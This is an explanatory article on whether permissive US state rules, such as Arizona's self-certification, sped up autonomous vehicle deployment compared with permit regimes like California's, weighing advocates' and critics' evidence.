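# Did permissive jurisdictions speed up the deployment of autonomous vehicles?

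## How self-driving cars are permitted and what "faster" can mean

An autonomous vehicle (AV), or self-driving car, is driven entirely by computer, at least in some places and conditions. Since 2011 governments have differed widely on whether and how to allow AVs on public roads. In a permissive jurisdiction, a company may run cars with nobody at the wheel without prior approval, or after declaring that it complies with the law. Under a permit regime, an authority must approve testing or deployment before it starts. Some jurisdictions have also required a human driver in every car. Advocates and critics disagree about whether permissive rules made driverless cars arrive sooner, and whether those rules affected the cars' safety. The record also bears on a broader dispute over artificial intelligence, in which some people hold that caution by one government or company achieves nothing because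 others will go ahead at the same speed (the futility claim).

### Levels of automation and the steps to deployment

Engineers and regulators grade driving automation from 0 to 5 on a scale maintained by SAE International, a professional body for vehicle engineers. In its *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), systems at Levels 3 to 5 perform the complete driving task. At lower levels, the person in the driver's seat is still driving. A Level 2 car can steer and brake at the same time, but its driver must watch the road constantly. A Level 3 car drives itself in limited conditions, and the human must take over on request. A Level 4 car drives itself within set limits of area, weather and speed, and no human needs to be ready to take over. A Level 5 car would do the same everywhere and in all conditions.

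Most commercial AVs operate at Level 4, according to *State of U.S. Automated Vehicle Policy* (Buckley, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a study for the transportation department of Washington, DC. Level 4 cars drive themselves only within set limits, which engineers call the operational design domain. A car outside its domain must either reach a state of minimal risk, such as a safe stop, or hand control to a human in the car or at a remote desk. A Level 4 car that is ready for one city is therefore not necessarily ready for another.

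Companies usually introduce self-driving cars in three stages. They first test with a safety driver, a person in the vehicle whose job is to take over if the computer makes a mistake. They then do driverless testing, which means running the vehicles on public roads without a safety driver before the service opens to the public. The last stage is deployment, which means regular driverless service to the public or to paying customers.

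California has written this sequence into its rules. *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), 2026) describes the version adopted in April 2026. A maker of light vehicles must complete 50,000 miles with a safety driver and another 50,000 without one before it may apply for deployment. A maker of heavy vehicles must complete 500,000 miles at each stage. Both must also submit a safety case, which is an evidence-based argument that the vehicle is safe to operate.

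A large company can easily meet the mileage requirement. A fleet of 50 cars, each driving 100 miles a day, would cover 50,000 miles in ten days. If California's rules slow anyone down, the review is the more likely cause. *California's New AV Rules Open Door to Heavy-Duty Deployment* (2026), a summary by the law firm Covington, describes how much the rules leave to the DMV. To grant a deployment permit, the agency must find that the company has tested enough to show that its system poses no unreasonable risk, a term the rules do not define. The company must also apply for a modified permit for any of seven kinds of change, even a change in the days of operation, and each modification can require more mileage and paperwork.

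### Who decides in the United States

In the United States, the federal government regulates vehicles through the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), while the states license drivers, register vehicles, set insurance requirements, and write and enforce traffic law. NHTSA explains that it does not approve cars before sale. Manufacturers certify that their own vehicles meet federal safety standards. Those standards cover only a small part of a vehicle, but every vehicle must also be free of unreasonable risk to safety, and NHTSA can investigate defects and oversee recalls when one is not. In the European Union, by contrast, authorities approve a vehicle type before it goes on the market.

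This division made sense when every car had a human driver. But an AV is both the vehicle and the driver, and Buckley and colleagues attribute gaps in oversight to this overlap.

The drafters of the federal standards assumed a human driver, so a robotaxi without a steering wheel or pedals still needs an exemption, even if a state permits it. In *The Road Ahead for Driverless Vehicles*, the lawyer Fischer (2026) reports that NHTSA granted the first exemption for commercial robotaxis in 2026. In *Musk's Robotaxis Under Investigation For Dodging Safety Standards*, the technology writer Bode (2026) identifies the recipient as Amazon's Zoox and describes a NHTSA investigation of Tesla for running its Cybercab in Austin without going through the exemption process. A conventional car with added sensors and a computer keeps its wheel and pedals and can meet the federal standards as they stand, so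 state rules are the main legal constraint on it.

Several proposals would shift some authority to the federal government. In February 2026, a House panel voted 12 to 11 to advance the SELF DRIVE Act, which would set federal rules for AVs and limit what states and cities may regulate (Smart Cities Dive, 2026). In May, a House committee voted 62 to 2 for a transport bill with a federal framework for commercial AVs such as trucks, according to the law firm Holland & Knight (2026). In July, Transportation Secretary Sean Duffy asked for a voluntary AV pilot program that would override state laws, in a letter quoted by Holland & Knight. However, Fischer notes that the national strategy Duffy's department published on September 3 did not change the division of authority or create binding obligations.

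State laws on self-driving cars differ partly because the early ones dealt with small test fleets and later ones with whole services. Buckley and colleagues add that states manage different roads under different conditions, and that legislatures have adopted a 2019 model law unevenly. MultiState's *Autonomous Vehicles*, an overview by a firm that tracks state legislation, also describes states that took a hands-off approach to attract AV companies. This is regulatory competition, in which governments loosen or shape rules to draw an industry from one another. A table that Buckley and colleagues reproduce, accurate to about June 2023, lists 23 states that allowed deployment in some form. Ten states and Washington, DC, allowed only testing, and six of those ten states, including New York, required an operator in the vehicle.

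### Three state models

In *National and State-Level Approaches to Automated Vehicle Certification* (2026), Ahsan, Al Hasan and colleagues at North Carolina State University reviewed the rules of nine states and Washington, DC, and sorted them into three models. Each model adds requirements to the one before it.

| Model | What a company must do | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline legal compliance | Meet federal standards and state traffic law, register the vehicle, carry insurance | Georgia, North Carolina |
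| Self-certification with oversight | All of the above; also file a plan for dealings with police, certify compliance through a state channel, and report to the state | Arizona, Washington |
| Prior permit | All of the above; also obtain a permit or authorization before operating | California, Pennsylvania, Texas, Washington, DC |

The first two models are permissive in the sense used here, and the third is a permit regime. Arizona uses the second model. A company files a written statement that its vehicles comply with federal law, can obey traffic law and can reach a state of minimal risk, along with a plan for how police should deal with them. The state does not approve the vehicles, but it can suspend a vehicle's registration if it finds the vehicle in unsafe condition and the company does not certify a correction. Arizona does not tie its requirements to stages of testing, so the company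 decides when to remove the safety driver. The Arizona Department of Transportation's *Autonomous Vehicles Testing and Operating in the State of Arizona* dates this approach to governor's orders of 2015 and 2018, which the legislature largely wrote into law in 2021.

The table classifies jurisdictions by their rules as of January 2026. The date matters most for Texas, which has required a permit only since September 1, 2025, so it belongs with the permissive states for the years in which companies built up their operations there.

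The permit group also varies widely, so whether a state has a permit is a weak guide to how strict it is. California has the most elaborate program of the ten. The Texas statute is brief and requires, among other things, a recording device in the vehicle. Washington, DC, has an interim permit program that requires a safety driver in every AV, so its permit does not allow driverless service. Ahsan and colleagues group Pennsylvania with the permit states, but in their detailed comparison they label its model self-certification with elaborate guidelines. Michigan falls between the first two models, and Wyoming only encourages companies to notify the state before they arrive.

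### California's two agencies

A company that wants to sell rides in driverless cars in California needs approval from two agencies. The Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) evaluates the vehicle and its technology, and the California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC) regulates the passenger service.

The company needs three DMV permits in turn, one for testing with a safety driver, one for driverless testing and one for deployment. CPUC's *Autonomous Vehicle Passenger Service Programs* describes the CPUC's own four programs, two pilots created in 2018 and two deployment programs created in 2020. Each pair has one program for cars with a safety driver and one for cars without. Companies in the pilots may carry passengers but not charge them. Companies in the deployment programs may charge fares, and Inside Global Tech's *CPUC Issues Its First Autonomous Vehicle Drivered Deployment Permits*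 (2022) indicates that they may also carry passengers from different parties in one car. The CPUC admits only companies that already hold the corresponding DMV permit, and for the two driverless programs it also requires a plan for passenger safety.

In California, a company can hold every DMV permit and still not be allowed to charge passengers. The date of an "approval" may therefore refer to the DMV's decision or the CPUC's, and the two can be far apart. The CPUC also uses "deployment" for paid rides with a safety driver in the car, which would not count as deployment under the definition above.

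### Relocation, local access and frontier pace

People who claim that permissive rules made AVs arrive "faster" may mean several things. One is relocation, in which activity moves to a place because of its rules but the total doesn't change. Another is local access, meaning that people in a given place can use driverless vehicles there. The most ambitious claim is about frontier pace, or how fast the most advanced developers improve the technology, wherever they work. A permissive rule could produce the first two effects without affecting the third.

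Suppose a company has 100 test cars, which together drive one million miles a year in State A, a permit state. It needs five million miles of testing before the cars can run without a safety driver. State B then drops all its conditions, and the company sends 60 of its cars there. Test driving in State B rises from nothing to 600,000 miles a year, which its governor can present as a new industry, while test driving in State A falls to 400,000 miles. The total is still one million, so the cars are ready after five years, as they would have been without the move. If the company then opens its first taxi service in State B, people there get access before people in State A, even though the technology has not arrived any sooner.

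The result is different if State A's permit rules had kept part of the fleet parked. Suppose the whole fleet drives 1.25 million miles a year after the move. The cars are then ready after four years, and State B's rule has sped up the development of the technology. State B's figures show a boom in both cases, so only the company's total mileage can distinguish them. Even the total helps only if a shortage of miles is holding the company back. A developer that is waiting for better software or more money gains little from looser rules.

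Writers on the subject mostly rely on four measures. The first is the date driverless service began in a city, which measures local access there. The earliest such date anywhere roughly marks frontier pace, though a first service may consist of a few cars on a few streets. The second is total driverless miles across all places, which tracks the frontier better. The third is driverless miles in one state, but without the total, it is unclear whether an increase is new driving or driving that moved from elsewhere. The fourth is fleet size, which depends on money and manufacturing as well as technology. It is useful mainly for measuring local access, since a city with ten driverless cars has little of it.

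The number of places served is the easiest measure to collect, but also the easiest to read too much into. Congressional Research Service's *Safety Considerations for Automated Passenger Vehicles* (2025) found vehicles with little or no role for a driver mostly in select cities in Arizona, California, Georgia and Texas. By July 2026 the Congressional Research Service had replaced the four names with "select cities across the country." Arizona, Georgia and Texas were permissive at the time of the original list, since the Texas permit requirement had not yet begun, while California required permits, so the list can be cited in support of either approach.

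The data are also uneven across states. California requires companies to report their testing miles, and its 2026 rules broaden the reporting. In the comparison by Ahsan and colleagues, Georgia and North Carolina ask for no AV reports, and Arizona asks mainly for prompt reports of crashes to police. Mileage figures for permissive states therefore tend to come from the companies, which choose what to publish.

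Even complete data could not directly show that permissive rules caused an earlier arrival, because no one can observe what would have happened under other rules. Researchers can compare places with different rules instead, but places do not get their rules at random. Level 4 cars work only in certain weather and on certain types of road, so a company might pick a dry city with wide streets whatever the law there. Deployment can also lead to new rules. Ahsan and colleagues connect the Texas permit requirement with growing deployment and emerging safety concerns. A comparison from 2026 would count Texas as a permit state with driverless services, although those services began before the state required a permit.

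The effect of permissive rules also depends on what they are compared with. If only State B had kept strict rules, the company might have gone to State C and lost little time. If every state had kept them, the company would have had nowhere to go, and any delay from permits would have reached the frontier. The futility claim rests on the first comparison and the claim that permissive rules sped up the technology as a whole rests on the second, so evidence for one does not establish the other.

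## The case that permissive rules brought driverless cars sooner

People who credit permissive rules with speeding up driverless cars usually start with Arizona. Doug Ducey, its Republican governor from 2015 to 2023, saw self-driving cars as another industry to win from California. He told the New York Times in *How Arizona became a driverless car utopia* (2017) that he had approached the chairman of Alphabet, Google's parent company, at a forum in early 2016 with a business card and talking points. Waymo, Alphabet's driverless-car company, opened a base in the Phoenix suburb of Chandler that August. In December, California stopped the ride-hailing company Uber from testing without a permit, and Ducey invited it to Arizona. "California may not want you, but we do," he said, as Galvan reported in *Uber moves self-driving cars from California to Arizona* (2016).

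Ducey mostly cited jobs and investment, and he insisted that having few rules did not mean putting people at risk, according to Fortune (2018). His transportation director, John Halikowski, told the Times that the state should not set rules when nobody really knew how the equipment would perform.

Think tanks later drew a general rule from Arizona's policy. Norman (2025), in *Autonomous Vehicles Thrive in Arizona's Free-Market Fast Lane*, a report for the Goldwater Institute in Phoenix, recommends "permissionless innovation," the principle that a new technology should be legal by default. Norman quotes the policy analyst Adam Thierer, who wrote that the principle "switches the burden of proof to those who favor preemptive regulation." R Street Institute's *Waymo's Arizona rollout is a black eye for the Golden State* applies the same idea to California. The state passed a law on self-driving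 cars in 2012 but missed its own January 1, 2015, deadline for rules on deploying them, so Waymo could not legally do near its own offices what it was doing in suburban Phoenix.

In *Paving the Way for Autonomous Vehicles*, Loyola (2025) of the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, wanted Level 4 cars deployed as widely and rapidly as possible. He would let federal law override state laws that get in the way, but he expected competition between states to advance deployment more than federal action would. He also wrote that states that allow AVs to operate differed little in practice from states that allow only testing, because every Level 4 car ran under a federal testing exemption. He was mistaken, since cars that keep their steering wheels and pedals need no exemption. His argument therefore doesn't show that Arizona's rules did little to speed up deployment. He also counted California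 as a testing-only state, although it already allowed deployment.

Google, Uber, GM and Ford fought California over its rules. Carmakers objected to reporting how often a car switched from computer to human control because they thought the figure was a misleading measure of safety. Uber praised Arizona's governor, Doug Ducey, for making the state an ideal place for its pilot.

Most of these advocates stood to gain. Ducey wanted to attract employers, the companies wanted fewer regulatory conditions, and the Goldwater Institute's *How Arizona Is Driving the Future with Driverless Cars* (2025) ends with an appeal for donations to fight regulation. Opponents, including unions whose members drive for a living, have interests too. The advocates' interests are a good reason to check their figures, but don't determine whether the argument is right.

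### How open roads could speed up the technology

The advocates rarely set out their reasoning in one place. Put together, it has five steps:

1. Self-driving systems improve with experience on the road.
2. Strict rules limit how much experience a company can collect.
3. A state with loose rules supplies the missing experience.
4. Safe operation in that state shows that the technology works.
5. Stricter states loosen their rules so as not to lose the industry.

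Researchers have good evidence that driving software improves with data. *Data Scaling Laws for End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2025) gives the usual relationship as L ∝ βx^c, where L is the system's error on driving it has not seen, x is the amount of training data, and β and c are constants for the problem. The exponent c is negative, so more data means less error. If c is −0.2, each doubling of the data cuts the error by about 13 percent. Going from one million miles to two million takes one million more miles, but going from 100 million to 200 million takes 100 million more for the same proportional gain. Access to another state's roads therefore helps a developer most when it has little data.

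*DriveVLA-W0* (2025) lists several studies that found roughly similar gains, but the gains can level off. In *Alpamayo-R1* (2025), researchers trained the same model on datasets of 100,000 to 2 million video segments. Increasing the data from 100,000 segments to 500,000 cut its error by 13.4 percent, but increasing it to 2 million brought the total reduction to only 14 percent. They kept the model small and the amount of training fixed, so a larger model might have made better use of the extra data.

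The kind of driving matters as well. *What Probing Reveals about Autonomous Driving* (2026) cites a study in which adding rare scenarios helped more than adding random ones. Because dangerous moments are rare, developers have a reason to drive a great deal, but also to find such moments elsewhere. The University of Michigan (2026) describes a team that trained a driving system on near misses as well as crashes, because near misses occur a thousand times more often than crashes in simulated testing. The team reported a 90 percent improvement in the vehicle's safety at the university's test track, which is much simpler than a city.

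The weakest step in the argument is the claim that strict rules limit this experience. Much of the research on data uses imitation learning, in which software learns to copy recorded driving, and a company can record human drivers in any state without an AV permit. Permit holders in California can also keep collecting miles with a safety driver aboard. Norman's main example of delay is that companies in California have waited more than two years between proposing deployment and getting on the road. This delays service to customers, but the cars can keep testing in the meantime. With a safety driver aboard, however, a company cannot learn how the system copes when nobody can take over, or how passengers and police behave around an empty driver's seat. The argument is strongest for this kind of experience, which companies need late in development.

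By November 2017, Waymo had more than 100 minivans carrying selected residents around Phoenix, Arizona. It had also begun testing in Chandler without an employee at the wheel, which no company had done before, according to the Times. Loose rules may not have been the only reason the company went there. Phoenix New Times mentions the region's dust storms and heat, which challenge the cars, alongside its laxer regulation.

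As evidence that the technology works, Norman cites Waymo's record of more than 20 million miles in the Phoenix area through September 2024. He reports 78 percent fewer crashes with injuries and 81 percent fewer crashes with airbag deployments than for human drivers. That many miles provide some evidence about injuries but very little about deaths. Americans drive about 3.2 trillion miles a year, and some 42,500 people died on the roads in 2022, or one for every 75 million miles. An average human driver would therefore probably have had no fatal crash in 20 million miles either. RAND, a nonprofit research organization, concluded in 2016 that test driving alone cannot provide enough evidence on deaths and injuries. Advocates can fairly reply that this is a reason to let services grow, since only a large service produces enough miles to settle the question.

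There are also signs that states watch one another, and in one case a permissive state responded to a stricter one. In March 2018, Ducey allowed cars with no human aboard, days after California changed its own rules, according to Smart Cities Dive. He said that Arizona had to "remain competitive." A more recent decision in California is harder to interpret. In *Robotaxis Make Headway in California*, a September 2026 column for the R Street Institute, Steven Greenhut welcomes the CPUC's decision to let Waymo expand from 6 counties to 18, which the commission approved in August after Waymo applied in January. Fear of losing the industry could explain that decision, but so could seven or more years of watching the cars operate.

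### Lives lost to delay

A separate argument is that if AVs kill fewer people per mile than the human drivers they replace, every year of delay leads to more deaths, even if the software never improves. Mark Rosekind, then the head of NHTSA, made this point in 2016 when he asked how many lives would be lost while regulators waited for perfection. Koopman notes in *How Safe Is Really "Safe Enough" for Autonomous Vehicles?* that some proponents call deployment a moral imperative, but he argues that lower net harm is only a starting point for calling AVs safe enough.

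The number of lives AVs save each year is roughly the number of road deaths, multiplied by the share of miles that AVs drive, multiplied by how much safer they are than people. With 40,000 deaths a year, AVs that drive 20 percent of all miles and are 10 percent safer save 800 lives. If they drive 80 percent of miles and are 90 percent safer, they save 28,800. A fleet of 4,000 robotaxis that each drive 50,000 miles a year covers 200 million miles, on which human drivers would cause two or three deaths. Delaying a fleet of that size by a year therefore leads directly to few deaths. The delay leads to many deaths only if it also postpones the time when most cars drive themselves.

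### RAND's model of early deployment

RAND's *The Enemy of Good* (2017), by Nidhi Kalra and David Groves, is the best-known study of this question. RAND's *With Driverless Cars, How Safe Is Safe Enough?* (2016) had already suggested that even cars slightly worse than human drivers might eventually save lives, if early use let developers improve them quickly. Kalra and Groves studied a more cautious policy, which lets consumers use AVs once they are 10 percent safer than the average human driver, and compared it with waiting until AVs are 75 or 90 percent safer.

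Kalra and Groves's (2017) *RAND Model of Automated Vehicle Safety (MAVS)* calculates road deaths each year with and without AVs, using assumptions the user supplies. These cover the growth of driving, the safety of ordinary cars, how fast AVs spread, whether they lead people to travel more, how safe they are at first and later, and whether older AVs can receive upgrades. Kalra and Groves state that the model does not predict how quickly AVs will spread or improve.

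They ran it for 500 possible futures. Canadian Underwriter's *Introducing autonomous vehicles sooner could save "hundreds of thousands" of lives* (2017) quotes the results. In the short term, the 10 percent policy saved more lives than the stricter ones in nearly all conditions. In the long term it did so in all of them, in many cases by more than half a million lives. RAND's *Why Waiting for Perfect Autonomous Vehicles May Cost Lives* (2017) works through two examples:

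| | Early introduction | Late introduction |
|---|---|---|
| Year AVs reach consumers | 2020 | 2040 |
| Safety at introduction | 10 percent better than human drivers | Nearly perfect |
| Time until AVs drive 80 percent of miles | 40 years | 30 years |
| Lives saved by 2070 | 1.1 million | 580,000 |

In the early case, the cars become about 90 percent safer than human drivers by 2035. In the late case, they are nearly perfect by 2040. Learning on public roads therefore brings near-perfect cars forward by only about five years, so most of the 520,000-life difference must come from people starting to switch 20 years sooner. The example depends mainly on the assumption that a safety rule keeps AVs from consumers. That was not true in 2020, when no company had a Level 4 car ready to sell to the public, even in states that would have allowed it on the road. The example also compares two policies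 for the whole United States, so it offers little evidence of what one state gains by having looser rules than its neighbors.

Kalra and Groves favored early deployment because adoption takes decades and because they expected the cars to improve faster in wide use. They acknowledged that waiting might not lead to more deaths if AVs improved quickly without widespread deployment, but they considered that implausible. They also worried about public reaction, and Kalra said that a backlash after a crash could "grind the industry to a halt." They concluded that a standard somewhere between "just better than average" and "nearly perfect" might save the most lives. Four months later an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona. Ducey suspended the company's testing in the state, and Uber stopped its self-driving operations in every city.

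Kalra's husband was president and co-founder of Nuro, an AV company, when the study came out. RAND disclosed this and said that he and his companies had no influence on the report. It paid for the work from gifts and its own income. Readers can check the study's assumptions, which matter more than the conflict of interest.

Data from operating services now bear on those assumptions. Greenhut cites a July 2026 study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which found that Waymo's driverless cars in San Francisco, Phoenix, Los Angeles and Austin had 68 percent fewer crashes per mile than human drivers, counting only crashes that a person would typically report to the police. IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* cautions that such comparisons are not easy to make with the available crash databases. Even so, the result supports the argument that delaying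 these particular cars leads to crashes that could have been avoided.

Waymo's crash record fits less well with RAND's view that large safety gains would require widespread deployment. In April 2025 Loyola put the number of Level 4 cars on American roads at a few thousand, mostly Waymo's. Waymo thus came close to RAND's 75 percent threshold, at least for ordinary crashes, while AVs were still a tiny share of traffic. Two of the four cities are in California, so it also did this while operating partly under a permit regime. Crash rates cannot show whether Waymo would have reached this level later without Arizona.

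### What the argument predicts

If the advocates are right, driverless services should have opened earlier in permissive states than in states that required permits but had similar weather and roads. If permissive rules also sped up the development of driverless cars overall, total driverless miles should have grown faster, and cars launched elsewhere should have benefited from what companies learned in permissive states.

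If permissive rules brought driverless cars sooner, companies should also name rules as a reason for moving. Such statements are weak evidence by themselves, because a company can praise one governor to put pressure on another. In December 2016 Uber shipped its cars to Arizona while declaring itself "100 percent committed to California." Stronger evidence would be a company that already held California's testing permits but still took its driverless testing to another state.

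Finally, if this case is right, stricter states would have loosened their rules after losing business, and officials would have given that loss as a reason. California's 2018 rules for driverless cars came more than two years after Arizona's first executive order, but that timing doesn't establish a link, because the rules grew out of a law California passed in 2012, before Ducey was governor of Arizona. Competition from Arizona may have hurried California's regulators, but they would have had to write the rules anyway.

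## Two opposing cases: rules only moved the cars, and oversight helps

Some critics of the case for permissive rules think rules affected only where companies drove, because engineering and money determined when the cars were ready. Others think oversight brings lasting service sooner, because it catches careless companies before a crash turns the public against the whole industry. These two views conflict, because if rules make no difference to timing, oversight cannot speed anything up.

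### Rules decided only where the cars went

On this view, a driverless service opens when the software is mature, the company has enough money and has mapped the streets in detail, and the roads are easy enough for its cars. The law then only affects which suitable place gets the service first.

American law was fairly open to autonomous vehicles from the start. Bryant Walker Smith, a law professor at the University of South Carolina, concluded in *Automated Vehicles Are Probably Legal in the United States* (2014) that a computer could probably already legally steer, brake and accelerate a car without real-time human input, because the law permits whatever it does not prohibit. If he was right, developers in 2014 were held back more by the technology than by the law. Philip Koopman, a Carnegie Mellon professor who has worked on self-driving safety for more than 25 years, made a similar point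 to a House subcommittee in July 2023. He said in *Written Testimony of Dr. Philip Koopman* (2023) that no regulation impeded the development of safe computer drivers and that companies could shop for a state with favorable laws.

Developers did complain about state rules. Reason's *Will Politicians Block Our Driverless Future?* describes March 2016 Senate testimony by Chris Urmson, who led Google's self-driving project. He counted 53 bills in 23 states over two years, and five state laws with no common definitions, and warned that such differences would hinder deployment. He objected to inconsistent new rules, and a state would not have solved that problem by loosening its own.

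Developing the technology took far longer than the legal debate. Koopman worked on a Carnegie Mellon project whose car drove 2,800 miles to San Diego in 1995, steering itself 98 percent of the way. He estimates that the industry has since spent perhaps $100 billion on the other 2 percent. In a research brief for an MIT task force, Leonard, Mindell and Stayton (2020) still expected fully automated driving to stay within limited regions and climates for at least another decade.

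Waymo also faced a tradeoff between demand and ease of driving. Full Stack Economics' *This map perfectly explains why Waymo hasn't expanded faster* describes the Phoenix suburbs as having quiet streets, but most people there drove their own cars. City centers, airports and college campuses had more paying customers but much harder traffic, a problem Arizona's governor could not solve.

Companies also didn't do everything Arizona allowed. In late 2017, Stern reported in the Phoenix New Times that self-driving cars rarely appeared on the area's freeways, and suggested that companies feared a mistake at 65 miles an hour. They were already testing heavily on Arizona's surface streets, so their own judgment of the risk probably limited their freeway driving.

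### Why easy miles may teach little

A permissive state allows more test miles, but how useful those miles are depends on what happens during them. *"Curse of rarity" for autonomous vehicles* (2022) attributes the difficulty of making AVs safe to the rarity of dangerous events and the enormous variety of situations in which they occur. Millions of test miles can therefore miss many dangerous situations.

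Kyle Vogt, the head of General Motors' driverless-car company Cruise, argued in a 2017 article carried by Government Technology that testing in San Francisco's traffic was necessary to release driverless vehicles sooner. His reason was that engineers encountered difficult situations there more often. Suppose a car comes upon an emergency vehicle blocking its lane once every 1,000 miles downtown and once every 50,000 miles in a quiet suburb. A fleet driving the same distance each day would then encounter as many such cases in a week downtown as in nearly a year in the suburb. Vogt had a San Francisco company to promote, but his reasoning agrees with the research on rare scenarios.

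Experience in one city may also transfer poorly to another. Missy Cummings, an engineer who became senior safety adviser at NHTSA in late 2021, writes in IEEE Spectrum's *What Self-Driving Cars Tell Us About AI Risks* that a fleet's model for detecting buses may become unreliable if the fleet moves to a city with different buses.

Waymo had to do a lot of new work when it expanded from Phoenix to San Francisco. It was already running a driverless public service in Phoenix when it called San Francisco's traffic an enormous engineering challenge (*Expanding our testing in San Francisco*, 2021). It drove more than 2.7 million miles in the city in 2021 with specialists behind the wheel (Waymo, 2022). California's testing permit covered that work. Waymo's time in Phoenix may still have shortened it, since the company brought software it had developed in dozens of cities.

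A company whose cars already drive safely without a human can prove it in a few places. Road crashes in the United States injure about 2.4 million people a year, or about one for every 1.3 million miles driven. If 300 cars each drive 50,000 miles a year, they cover 15 million miles, over which human drivers would injure about 11 people. If the fleet injured only two, that would be good evidence of a large improvement. One metropolitan area has room for 300 cars. Proving a reduction in deaths takes far longer. The Regulatory Review's *State Regulation Fosters Autonomous Vehicle Development* cites a RAND estimate of more than 500 years at the testing rates of the time.

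Some advocates of permissive rules partly agree. The Goldwater Institute report that recommends Arizona's model also describes AVs as an innovation that "will arrive whether they like it or not." If so, opening a state's roads affects when its residents get the cars, but not when the cars are ready.

Permissive rules probably did affect where companies put their cars. PYMNTS's *Why Does Arizona Get All Those Self-Driving Tests?* notes the state's flat roads and mild weather but reports that, by most accounts, the governor's attitude mattered most to Uber and others. For Florida, Axios' *Nothing but sunshine for AVs in Florida* (2019) credits the weather, the population and lenient laws.

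If rules only changed where companies deployed their cars, then permissive states with difficult weather or few customers should have attracted few cars. Companies should also have entered rich, dense cities once their cars could drive there, even where they needed permits. Smith observes in *Written Testimony of Professor Bryant Walker Smith* (2026) that some companies chose California for certainty, others chose Texas for flexibility, and Waymo chose both. Total driverless miles should have followed advances in software and funding, without jumping each time another state opened. Drive Sweden's *AV-politik står i centrum i USA!* (2026) judged that the leading companies largely had the technology in place, so on this view services should now be opening in quick succession under both kinds of rules.

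The view that rules only moved the cars would be wrong if a company had safe driverless cars and the money to run them, but kept them parked because no suitable place would allow them. Such a case would be hard to find in the United States, where some state has always been open to driverless cars.

### What states gain by bidding for tests

If rules only move cars around, states that loosen them are competing for a fixed amount of activity. The German Marshall Fund's 2017 paper *How Not To Prepare For the Self-Driving Revolution* doubts that even the winners gained much. Virginia's governor wanted his state to be the "capital of autonomous vehicles," and Colorado celebrated when an Uber subsidiary's self-driving truck carried beer 120 miles across the state. A news search for the Colorado trip found more than 3,000 stories, but only six were from April or May, about six months after the trip.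 The paper sees little reason for a business to move to a state because of a single test, especially if the state has no major car industry or leading research university.

A CityLab article summarized by Urbanism Next advises states not to compete for pilot projects, but to decide whether they want an active role in the technology. Michigan had more to gain than most states because its car industry could develop and build the vehicles as well as host tests.

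The places that did benefit often had other advantages. Insurance Journal (2018) reports that Chandler, Arizona, hoped to become a key part of the national supply chain for AVs. Its economic development director said that Waymo's arrival had opened up much more activity, but that many suppliers were already there. Pittsburgh's mayor, William Peduto, thought companies wanted clear rules and experienced local officials, according to The Regulatory Review. His city had worked with Carnegie Mellon's robotics researchers for years.

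Hosting AVs also takes public money and time. Smith describes local officials who give companies maps of schools and information about special events, and emergency crews who wake sleeping passengers and move stuck cars. He considers this work a subsidy that few people notice. States also gave up some public control. According to The Conversation's *Driverless cars*, they dropped barriers to attract experiments while cities and citizens had little say.

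The critics predicted that most of the attention and jobs would leave when the tests ended. It would count against them if a permissive state gained lasting engineering work despite starting without a car industry, a technical workforce or a strong university. Chandler is not such a case, because Intel already employed 10,000 people in the area.

### Oversight as a way to go faster

In *We Need New Rules for Self-Driving Cars* (Issues in Science and Technology, 2018), Jack Stilgoe, a social scientist who studies new technologies, argues for learning in public. He starts with Joshua Brown, who died in Florida in 2016 when his Tesla hit a truck with its Autopilot software engaged. The car was not an AV in the sense used here, because Brown was supposed to watch the road, but the crash showed how little outsiders could learn. With Tesla's help, the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB),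 the federal agency that investigates transport accidents, established that the car had not detected the truck, but could not establish why.

Stilgoe objects that each company learns from its own data and keeps the lessons private. He wants companies to share data so they can learn from each other's failures, as happens in aviation, where no one died on a commercial passenger jet in 2017. The NTSB also recommended data sharing after Brown's death. *A Crash Course for Robotaxis* (Issues in Science and Technology, 2026) makes a similar proposal and adds that US airlines had no passenger deaths in 10 of the last 15 years. The comparison with aviation supports the claim that shared learning improves safety, but it offers less support for the claim that shared learning is fast, because aviation took about a century to reach that record.

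Stilgoe also supports approval before sale. He cites the philosophers David Danks and Alex John London, who propose a regulator like the Food and Drug Administration that would test systems before release and monitor them afterward. He warns that the next crash could endanger the technology's future if the public lacks confidence in it.

Cummings thinks companies will not do enough on their own. She argues that software moves human error from the driver to the programmer, where it can stay hidden until a crash. In her view, testing on real roads is the main way to find such errors, and companies rushing to market will cut corners on it without regulation and clear standards. She wants regulators to set operating limits and issue permits based on them, but she opposes a ban or even a pause. She also says that federal and state transport departments have too few people who understand the technology.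 This weakens her argument for permits, since an agency that cannot judge a safety case can delay a good company and approve a bad one.

In his testimony, Koopman also blames financial pressure. Companies need to reach milestones to win their next round of funding, and with almost no rules for the computer driver, they may gamble on avoiding a serious crash. But the oversight he proposes is lighter than California's permit regime. Companies would certify that they follow their own industry's safety standards and publish data on crashes and other incidents. Koopman has a professional stake in the proposal because he is the main author of one of those standards, UL 4600.

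Koopman thinks the race that matters is to put safe, reliable cars on the road in large numbers, which requires public trust. He estimates in *Robotaxi Scaling Is Just Beginning* that every tenfold increase in a fleet brings a new set of problems. A fleet of ten cars can succeed by not hitting things, but with 100, blocked streets and unsafe drop-offs become a concern. With 1,000, strange situations arise often, and with a million, one-in-a-million events are a constant problem.

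Good average safety may not protect a company from public anger about such events. In an online exchange about a Waymo safety investigation, Koopman predicted that society would compare robotaxis with human drivers incident by incident, whatever the overall statistics. Cummings describes how opinion in San Francisco turned negative as stalled cars blocked streets and emergency crews. Smith adds that a community's power to restrict AVs works like a release valve that prevents a larger backlash. He would advise against local bans but thinks AVs could survive a few.

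There is some direct evidence that oversight builds trust. *A User-driven Design Framework for Robotaxi* (2026) found that riders' trust came partly from government supervision, and that some riders felt reassured when companies tested with safety operators before opening to the public. These are riders' own accounts and do not show whether oversight led more people to ride. Companies can also build trust through openness, without a permit. Waymo publishes safety data, including a reported 91 percent reduction in serious-injury crashes, that *Building Trust Through Transparency* (Fung, Kilander and Shannon, 2026) describes as among the most extensive available. Drive Sweden's *AV politics take center stage* reports that Waymo was largely praised for its handling of incidents in both Los Angeles and Austin, which had different rules.

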